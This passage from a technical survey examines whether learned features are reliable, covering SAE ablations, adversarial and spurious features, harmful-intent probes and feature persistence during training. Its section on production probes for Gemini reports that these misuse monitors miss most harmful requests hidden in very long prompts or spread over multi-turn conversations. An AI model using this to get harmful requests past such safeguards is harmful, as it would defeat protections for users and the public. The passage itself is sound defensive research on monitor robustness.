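Cho and colleagues interpret the high rank preservation in the LlamaScope models as redundancy, with other latents making up for the missing one. But Llama-3.1-8B had by far the largest median drop in the final logit. A token can keep its rank within a layer even when removing the latent substantially lowers the token's final logit, so rank preservation doesn't show that the model can do without the latent. They also tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other SAE families only on different models, so the difference in rank preservation could come from the models rather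 than the SAEs.

Comparisons within one model provide better evidence that the choice of SAE affects the result. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38 with the GemmaScope SAE and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK SAE. Across 627 matched pairs from two Gemma models, removing BatchTopK latents moved the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for GemmaScope.

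These families use different rules to select active latents. GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, whereas BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text. To isolate the effect of the rule, Cho and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK, which keeps the k strongest latents at each position, in SAEs of the same size. This time, JumpReLU latents had the larger effect on rank. The researchers infer that other aspects of training explain the difference between the families, but this second comparison covered only one layer of one model.

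The number of active latents also affected the result. In that layer, removing a single-token latent lowered the logit by 0.152 on average when the TopK SAE allowed 25 active latents, but by only 0.036 when it allowed 100. With fewer active latents, each may have to represent more of the model's activation. Changing the SAE can therefore make a latent look about four times as important, even though the language model is the same.

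## Does the feature still classify when the data change?

An ablation test shows that a network needs a feature to classify the data used in the test, but later inputs may differ from those data. Someone may alter a single input slightly, choosing the change that most disrupts the classification. The whole dataset may also change, for example when photographs of birds come from new places. A feature can remain reliable under one kind of change and fail under the other.

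### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied inputs with alterations too small for a person to notice but large enough to make a network misclassify them. Their definitions cover tasks with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, so the activation of a unit or along a direction qualifies. They rescale f to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

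E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the data distribution, the population from which the samples come. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so ρ measures how well the two agree on average. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[min_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is a change to the input, and Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes of at most 0.01 per pixel. The minimum is the value under the most damaging allowed change, found separately for each input. A useful, non-robust feature matches the label on ordinary inputs, but its worst-case average is below zero.

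Suppose the classes are equally common, and features A and B are weighted sums of pixels that equal +1 or −1 on every real image. If each pixel can change by 0.01, a feature's value can shift by at most 0.01 times the total absolute value of its weights. That total is 30 for A and 120 for B.

| Feature | Images on which it matches the label | Usefulness | Largest shift | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
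| A | 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 |

Feature B classifies ordinary images better than feature A, but it does worse than chance on altered ones. Ordinary training rewards agreement with the label on unaltered inputs, so it doesn't favour A. Adversarial training penalises B because it uses the worst-case version of each training input.

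Ilyas and colleagues credit Gabriel Goh with finding a loophole in the definition. For example, a quantity u might have variance 1, be unrelated to A and the label, depend on different pixels from A, and be able to shift by 2. The combined feature (A + u)/√2 would then have a usefulness of 0.8/√2 = 0.57 and a robust usefulness of (0.5 − 2)/√2 = −1.06. It would count as useful and non-robust, even though all its useful information comes from A, which is robust.

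### Training a new network on fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn a classification. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each image.
3. Change the image's pixels slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class, and replace its label with that class.
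4. Train a new network on the altered images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because a picture of a dog, with no visible change, may be labelled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels in two ways. In the random version, the visible content of an image has almost no connection with its new label. In the fixed version, all images of one class get the same new label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". The visible content then predicts the new labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would misclassify ordinary images.

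| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the fixed version, a network that relied only on visible content would score lower, because it would label every dog a cat. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned the fragile features even though an easier rule was available.

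This is a stronger test of sufficiency than ablating all the other features in a trained network, because the other features keep their natural values but no longer predict the right class. The new network also has to learn the classification, and it is tested on unaltered images, so quirks of the alterations can't explain its success. That success rules out Goh's loophole in practice, because if the alterations had only moved useless quantities like u, the new network would have learned nothing that helped on ordinary images.

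The test covers fragile features as a group, so it doesn't show that any single one is sufficient. It also doesn't measure how much the original network relied on them. In the random version, the alterations can slightly change robust features too, and Goh found that this leakage alone could produce a small amount of test accuracy. The fixed version is safer from this leakage because its robust features point towards the wrong class.

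In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep only the robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and generated new images that produced nearly the same activations in its second-to-last layer as the originals. Each new image started from an unrelated photograph, so that features the network didn't use would not predict the label. An ordinary network trained on these images classified well and resisted some attacks. When the researchers used an ordinary network to generate the images instead, the new network still classified well but had almost no resistance.

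### The same features under other learning methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that this evidence comes only from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tested three methods that don't use labels:

- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to different versions of the same image
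- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in missing patches
- diffusion, which trains it to remove noise.

Li and colleagues extracted robust and non-robust features from supervised networks, trained new networks on each set, and fitted a linear probe to each new network. Their relative score divides the probe's accuracy by its accuracy after training on ordinary images, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.791 with robust features and 0.433 with non-robust ones. In the worst of the four methods, which included supervised learning, the scores were 0.791 and 0.307. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues reported supervised accuracies of 85.4% and 82.3% on similar datasets.

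A score of 0.307 is low but probably better than guessing. If a method reached 80% accuracy on ordinary images, guessing among ten classes would score 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained by the other three methods. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
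| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked images | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set of features worked best with the method that produced it, although features from masked images did almost as well with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method.

There is also reason to doubt the robust features. A supervised network trained on the robust images was only 12.4% accurate under a stronger attack that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. With the other learning methods, robust features gave almost no protection. But this kind of result depends on details of training. In a related test with a different type of attack, randomly flipping and cropping the training images raised accuracy under attack from 8.2% to 19.5%.

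The objection changes the standard of usefulness more than it contradicts the original result. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, and they point out that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. There is no particular reason for a method trained without labels to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. Still, Li and colleagues' results show that a feature can be sufficient for one kind of learner and nearly useless for another, so a claim of sufficiency should specify the learning method.

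The difference between methods is also a matter of degree. Li and colleagues made alterations designed to disrupt contrastive learning and measured how much they harmed classification. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 70.3%. It fell to 59.8% after they removed two components specific to contrastive learning, and to 33.2% with a still simpler objective. An attack aimed directly at a classifier reduced accuracy to 0.8%.

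Some alterations that fool a network may not involve useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Showing that a network relied on a predictive but fragile feature therefore requires the retraining test as well as an altered image that fools the network.

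### Features that predict by accident

A feature may withstand small alterations and still predict the class only because of how the data were collected. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives several examples from earlier research. Most ImageNet photographs of butterflies also show flowers, and most photographs of a fish called the tench show someone holding it. Networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-rays. Researchers call such a link between a feature and the label a spurious correlation. The earlier colour experiment deliberately created one with its blue birds and red backgrounds.

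The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, but 240 of the 4,795 training images, or 5%, reverse the pattern. If the two classes were equally common, the background's usefulness would be 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. It would fall to 0 in a set where each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. The background would probably still count as robustly useful on the original data, since tiny changes to pixels don't turn land into water. A robustly useful feature can therefore stop predicting the class when features occur together at different rates, because robust usefulness only covers small changes to each input.

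Average accuracy can hide a network's reliance on the background, because a network that relies on the background will still classify most images correctly. Researchers therefore divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and report the accuracy on the worst group.

A network may have learned about birds even if it scores low in the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They tested each network on ordinary combinations of bird and background, and on the same birds against plain grey.

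| Training images | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, and it misclassified most images in its worst group. But on images with the background removed, it classified birds almost as accurately as a network trained only on such images, so it had learned a reliable feature but gave it too little weight.

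These networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied much of their knowledge of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a picture that was harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The label always matched the bottom half. When the digit also matched the label on every training image, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. A linear probe fitted to balanced data could still decode the harder feature accurately from the last convolutional layer for two of the three kinds of picture, but not for photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label on only 99% of training images, the probe did well on all three.

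### Retraining the last layer

If the reliable feature is already there, a new last layer may be enough to correct the network. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is

3 × background + 1 × bird

where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network calls it a landbird. On grey, with the background at 0, the same bird scores 1 and the network gets it right. Changing the weights to 0.5 and 2 raises the score on land to 1.5 without changing either feature. The example is simplified, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores on Waterbirds were in fact close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

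Their method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network in the usual way, then replaces its last layer with one fitted to a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. The earlier layers stay the same. The new layer is a logistic regression, so it is a linear probe that becomes part of the classifier. The researchers took the balanced data from the validation set, keeping every example in the smallest group and the same number from each of the others. They repeated the fit on ten random selections and averaged the weights. A penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

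They compared the method with Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs a group label for every training example. The four datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of images show blond men. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are more common in contradictory sentence pairs. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on which kinds of people a comment mentions.

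| Dataset | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, Group DRO | Average accuracy, original → new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Training a new last layer worked about as well as retraining the whole network. Average accuracy fell because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the accidental feature helps.

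A network's reliance on the wrong feature can come from layers before the last one. Image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape. When texture and shape indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose the class indicated by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with full retraining.

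According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and others used the method in 2022 to compare training procedures, and found that ordinary training produced features nearly as good as those from specialised procedures such as Group DRO. But *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group while remaining susceptible to spurious correlations. This may be because the accidental feature is still present in the activations, and balancing the data removes only the correlations that someone has identified. The method also needs group labels, a practical obstacle that *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) tries to avoid.

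### Sparse and dense probes on unfamiliar prompts

A probe can also rely on incidental patterns in its training data. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expected probes on a few SAE latents to be less vulnerable to this than dense probes, which use the whole activation vector. If each latent stands for one meaningful concept, a probe limited to a few of them should be less able to pick up irrelevant details.

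Researchers tested this on harmful intent, meaning that a user asks a language model for help in causing harm. They fitted probes to layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. The shifted test set contained 3,850 prompts from other collections and used different templates. Some templates disguised a harmful request, while others made harmful-looking text innocuous, for example by asking the model only to repeat it in capitals.

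The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single latent did worse even on the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents did nearly as well as the dense probe on familiar prompts, but were clearly worse on the shifted ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, though the result agrees with what Kantamneni and colleagues found on other shifted data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap with the dense probe.

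Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost information that mattered more when the data changed. Smith and colleagues fitted dense probes to the reconstruction and compared them with probes on the original activations. Using the reconstruction lowered AUC by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on shifted prompts, or by 0.039 with the SAE trained on chat data.

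Smith and colleagues offer other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts. An SAE may also represent accidental features as well as it represents meaningful ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not make it more likely to use the meaningful ones.

In one respect, the comparison favoured the dense probe, because the researchers had removed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts before the final tests. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents responded to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, whereas the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A dense probe fitted to the original prompts might have learned these differences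 and scored below 0.999.

Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not the quality of SAEs themselves, so even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought a fairer test would have a person inspect the latents and exclude the irrelevant ones. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the study, replied that an SAE should be useful on tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts.

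Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that most comparisons may underestimate SAEs because they use clean labels and little distribution shift. This criticism applies less to Smith and colleagues, who deliberately changed the data. But the dense probe's score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so their shift can't have been difficult for it.

### Probes that monitor a deployed model

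Google DeepMind encountered a harder shift in the data when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fitted these probes to activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. The results informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

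The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and short synthetic conversations. They then tested the probes on prompts containing large amounts of computer code and on conversations that became malicious only over several turns. The harmless code prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before, after or among the code. For comparison, the table includes a language-model classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions.

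| Classifier | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, conversations | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
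| Attention probe, also fitted to long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (500 − 100)/200 = 2, which indicates harm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

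The second probe is fitted in the same way, but at test time it keeps a moving average that gives equal weight to the current token's score and the previous average. Its final score is the highest value this average reaches. This change cut the miss rate on long prompts from 99.1% to 1.7%. The direction could therefore still detect the request in a long prompt, but the first probe's averaging had hidden the signal. Someone who saw only the first probe's result might have concluded that the feature itself had failed.

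Taking the highest value creates a different problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. The second probe's false alarm rate rose from 1.0% on short harmless prompts to 13.6% on long ones. It also falsely flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, so its low miss rate on malicious conversations is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

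The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it too loses a short request among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. The version that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests calculates a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest. For a window that ends at token t, the score is

Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

where j runs over the ten tokens, v_j is a token's score and α_j is its weight. A stray token then has less effect than it would alone, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute a short harmful passage. This probe missed only 3.0% of harmful long prompts, although the researchers had fitted it only to short ones. Fitting an attention probe to long prompts as well worked slightly better, but made training 22 times as expensive.

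The chosen probe still missed 26.3% of malicious conversations, compared with 8.6% of harmful short prompts, even though the training data included synthetic examples. The language-model classifier missed fewer, but it also did worse on conversations than on short prompts.

These miss rates aren't directly comparable with the AUCs of Smith and colleagues. If a distribution shift lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUC. But a deployed monitor needs a fixed threshold, so it would miss more harmful prompts. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses. A different weighting would change the numbers in the table.

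The researchers also had the chosen probe decide clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Combining them helps only when the probe's score reflects its uncertainty. In the averaging example, the long harmful prompt scored −0.999 and a harmless one would score −1, so a probe that treated the harmless prompt as a clear case would almost certainly treat the harmful one the same way and not pass it on.

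## Does the feature last through training or disappear?

The tests so far examine a network after training. With checkpoints saved during training, an experimenter can also find out when a feature appeared and whether it survived, but this requires a rule for matching features across checkpoints. The rule is simple for regions of the input, because the experimenter can examine the same patch of the same photograph at every checkpoint. SAE latents are harder to match, because separately trained SAEs number their latents in unrelated orders and may divide up the activations differently.

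### Parts of the image that a layer retains

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, measured how much information a layer keeps about each patch of a photograph. They added random noise to the image and looked for the largest amount that left the layer's activations almost unchanged. If a patch can change a lot with little effect on the activations, the layer has discarded most of the information about it.

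Let σ_i be the standard deviation of the noise in patch i. The discarded information is the entropy of that noise,

H_i = ln σ_i + ½ ln(2πe)

The second term is the same for every patch, so only σ_i matters for comparisons. The method chooses the noise levels that minimise

E‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² / δ² − α · Σ H_i

Here x is the original image, x′ is the noisy one, f gives the layer's activations and E is the average over random noise. The constant δ² is the typical size of the change caused by a small, fixed amount of noise, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises noise that changes the activations, and the second rewards adding more noise.

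A patch is a retained input unit if its entropy is lower than the background's average by more than a threshold b, usually 0.2. For example, if every background patch tolerates noise of 0.10, a patch on a bird's head that tolerates only 0.07 is retained, because its entropy is lower by ln(0.10/0.07) = 0.36. A patch that tolerates 0.09 is not, because its entropy is lower by only 0.11. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a patch passes if the noise it tolerates is more than about 18% below the background's.

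Cheng and colleagues call such a patch a visual concept. In *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) extended the work to text and 3D objects and call such a part of the input a knowledge point. Unlike the regional features of the same name described earlier, this kind of knowledge point is a part of the input and need not favour any class.

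The retention ratio compares the patches retained at the end with all those retained at any time:

ρ = |S_M| / |S_1 ∪ S_2 ∪ … ∪ S_M|

S_j is the set of patches retained after epoch j, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, and M is the last epoch. If a network retains 100 different patches over the course of training and 40 of them are still retained at the end, ρ is 40/100 = 0.4, and the other 60% were transient.

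The ratio ρ counts only patches on the foreground object. Both papers illustrate transience with a network that learns to use a tree branch and later stops using it. But the branch is part of the background, so losing it would not affect ρ.

Measurement noise can also lower the ratio. Suppose nothing changes during training, but every patch lies so close to the threshold that it randomly passes half the time. After ten epochs, nearly every patch will have passed at least once, but only half will pass at the end, so ρ will be about 0.5. Repeating the measurement on a single checkpoint would show how much of the apparent loss comes from patches that cross the threshold by chance.

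### Distilled networks and networks trained from scratch

Cheng and colleagues used the ratio to study distillation. They expected a student network to learn more directly than a network trained from scratch, which must learn which parts of the image are useful. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher and learned to match the teacher's activations in one fully connected layer. The researchers then froze the weights up to that layer and trained the remaining layers on the labels.

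The table gives some of the retention ratios. The datasets contain photographs of birds (CUB), land mammals (ILSVRC) and everyday objects (Pascal VOC).

| Network and fully connected layer | Dataset | Distilled | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, first | CUB | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| VGG-19, first | CUB | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| VGG-11, second | CUB | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50, third | CUB | 0.43 | 0.53 |
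| ResNet-50, first | ILSVRC | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16, second | ILSVRC | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| VGG-16, second | Pascal VOC | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The distilled network had the higher ratio in most comparisons, but the network trained from scratch did better in about a quarter of them. Cheng and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the shallow architectures of AlexNet and VGG-11, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the result also reversed in VGG-16 and several ResNets.

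A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that fewer patches were transient. In the first row, the student retained about 44 foreground patches per image at the end, and the network trained from scratch retained 22.5. Dividing by the ratios suggests that the student retained about 66 patches at some point and the other network 45, so each dropped about 22. This calculation is rough because it combines averages over images, but it suggests that the student's ratio was higher because it kept more patches.

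The gap between the two networks also depends on the threshold, b. Zhang and colleagues repeated this comparison with b at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The student's ratio fell from 0.69 to 0.66 and then 0.62, while the other network's rose from 0.49 to 0.50 and then 0.53. The student stayed ahead, but the gap shrank from 0.20 to 0.09.

The students also reached their largest number of retained foreground patches sooner, as measured by the distance their weights had travelled. This distance is the sum of the weight changes from every epoch, divided by the size of the initial weights. For the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 on birds, it averaged 0.64 for the student and 2.38 for the network trained from scratch, and it varied much less between images for the student.

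These comparisons don't isolate the effect of distillation, because the teachers had already learned from ImageNet, so their students benefited indirectly from many more photographs than the networks trained from scratch did. A fairer test of whether distillation makes features less likely to disappear during training would use a teacher trained only on the student's dataset. The researchers also trained teachers this way, and the students generally retained more foreground patches than networks trained from scratch. For this experiment, however, the researchers reported the number and location of retained patches, not the retention ratio.

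### Simple interactions before complex ones

A network can keep the same patches throughout training but combine them differently. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore tracked interactions, the joint effects of several input parts on the class score. They trained image, text and 3D-object classifiers for 512 epochs. At different epochs, they computed the interactions among ten parts of each input and summed the strength of the salient ones for each order (the number of parts involved).

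Before training, interactions of middle order dominated, which simple counting can explain. Ten parts can form 10 single-part sets, 45 pairs, 252 sets of five and one set of ten. If an untrained network's interactions are random noise of similar size, their total strength will be greatest at the middle orders, which have the most sets.

Training then had two phases. In the first, the middle- and high-order interactions faded until almost only interactions among a few parts remained. In the second, the network gradually added higher-order interactions. The researchers found this pattern in LeNet, AlexNet, three VGG networks, two small BERT models and DGCNN, a network for 3D objects.

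Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to derive the two phases mathematically in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. They report that their theory predicts the changes in real networks well.

Interactions that appear late in training seem to generalise less well. For each class and order, Zhang and colleagues averaged each interaction's effect separately over training images and test images. They compared the two sets of averages using Jaccard similarity, which divides their overlap by their union. If two interactions average +2 and −1 on training images and +1 and −1 on test images, the overlap is 1 + 1 = 2 and the union is 2 + 1 = 3, so the similarity is 0.67. In the four image networks they tested, similarity fell as order rose.

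Measurement error grows with the size of the set and may account for some of that fall. Noisy averages from two groups of images will look dissimilar even if the underlying interactions are the same. The researchers also picked image patches at random, which don't correspond from one photograph to the next.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 0.17% of the training samples. A network can fit such samples only by memorising them, and the networks used interactions of much higher order for these samples than for correctly labelled ones.

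They also measure overfitting by the gap between test loss and training loss, and they defined the end of the first phase as the epoch when this gap began to grow. The coincidence they report between the second phase and the start of overfitting is therefore true by definition. They did find that few high-order interactions remained at that epoch. Test accuracy was still rising in the second phase, so the network was learning useful features alongside those that generalised poorly.

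An interaction can also drop out of the count of salient interactions even if its effect stays the same. Ren and colleagues call an interaction salient if its effect is at least 3% of the average difference between the class score on a complete input and on a fully masked one. That difference tends to grow as a network learns. If it rises from 1 to 10, the threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.30, and an interaction with a constant effect of 0.10 no longer counts as salient.

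The results also give only totals for each order, so they don't show how any particular interaction changed during training. If one pair of patches lost its interaction while another pair gained one of equal strength, the total for pairs would stay the same. To show that a specific interaction is transient, an experimenter has to measure the same set of parts from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### Following latents through the training of a language model

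Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed individual features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. At each of seven checkpoints, they trained a separate SAE on each of four layers. The checkpoints were at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, the last being the finished model.

They then recorded every latent's activation on the same 20,000 tokens and matched latents between consecutive checkpoints.

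1. Discard latents that fire on fewer than 0.5% of the tokens.
2. Calculate r, the correlation between the activations of each remaining latent at one checkpoint and each at the next.
3. Pair the latents one to one so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible.
4. Accept a pair only if r is at least 0.5. An unmatched latent at the earlier checkpoint counts as a death, and one at the later checkpoint as a birth.

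Because the third step maximises the total, a latent doesn't always get its best match. Suppose latent A has correlations of 0.80 with X and 0.70 with Y, while B has 0.75 with X and 0.20 with Y. Pairing A with X and B with Y gives a total of 1.00, while pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.45. The procedure therefore chooses the second pairing, even though A correlates more strongly with X.

The correlation cutoff of 0.5 turns gradual change into a yes-or-no event. Suppose a latent fires with equal strength on 10% of tokens, and at the next checkpoint its counterpart fires on only 30% of those tokens. The correlation is 0.53, so the latent counts as surviving. If the counterpart fires on 20% of them, the correlation is 0.43, and the procedure records the death of one latent and the birth of another.

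A chain of accepted matches can also end at a feature unlike the one it started from. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1. Stecher and colleagues checked for this by directly comparing the activations of long-lived latents at step 1,000 with those in the finished model. They report that the correlations were already high.

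A latent counted as persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 persistent latents and the larger one had 49. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the smaller model already had 37 of its 51 (73%) and the larger one had 29 of its 49 (59%). The smaller model still predicted text poorly at that point, with a loss above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end. About a third of the persistent latents were already weakly active before training began.

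The early dates result partly from how persistence is defined. A latent first seen at step 80,000 can appear in only three checkpoints, so it cannot count as persistent. Stecher and colleagues found a higher share of early latents under stricter definitions, with 86% when they required five checkpoints and 100% when they required all six. They see this as support for their conclusion, but a latent present at all six must have been there at step 1,000.

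Latents that fired on many tokens early on were much more likely to last. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In the larger model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. Some of this difference may come from matching, since each new SAE has more examples from which to recover a latent that fires on many tokens.

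The researchers also tried to predict whether a latent would become persistent from six properties of its activations at step 1,000. The AUC was 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. But only 1.2% of the candidates in the smaller model were persistent, and of the 37 the predictor ranked highest, just four were. The predictor is much better than chance but of little use for picking out individual latents.

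### What removing the persistent latents does

To test whether the models used the persistent latents, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from the four layers and measured the increase in next-token loss beyond the SAEs' own reconstruction error. They repeated this with two control groups of similar size, chosen using a hierarchy in which one latent sits above another if it fires on most of the tokens that activate the other. The first group held similar positions in the hierarchy to the persistent latents but lasted fewer than four checkpoints. The second consisted of "leaves", narrow latents with nothing below them.

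| Latents removed | Pythia-160M: increase in loss (95% interval) | Pythia-410M: increase in loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent, similar position | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

When the loss rises by 0.90 nats, the model's probability for the correct next token falls, on geometric average, to e^−0.90 = 41% of its previous value. A rise of 0.14 nats lowers it to 87%.

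In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent latents overlap between 0.51 and 0.90, so the evidence for a difference is weak. Because all the groups were tested on the same text, an interval for the difference itself would be more informative. Stecher and colleagues also report that removing the persistent latents had about 91 times the effect of removing the leaves, but that ratio has little meaning because the effect of removing the leaves was indistinguishable from zero.

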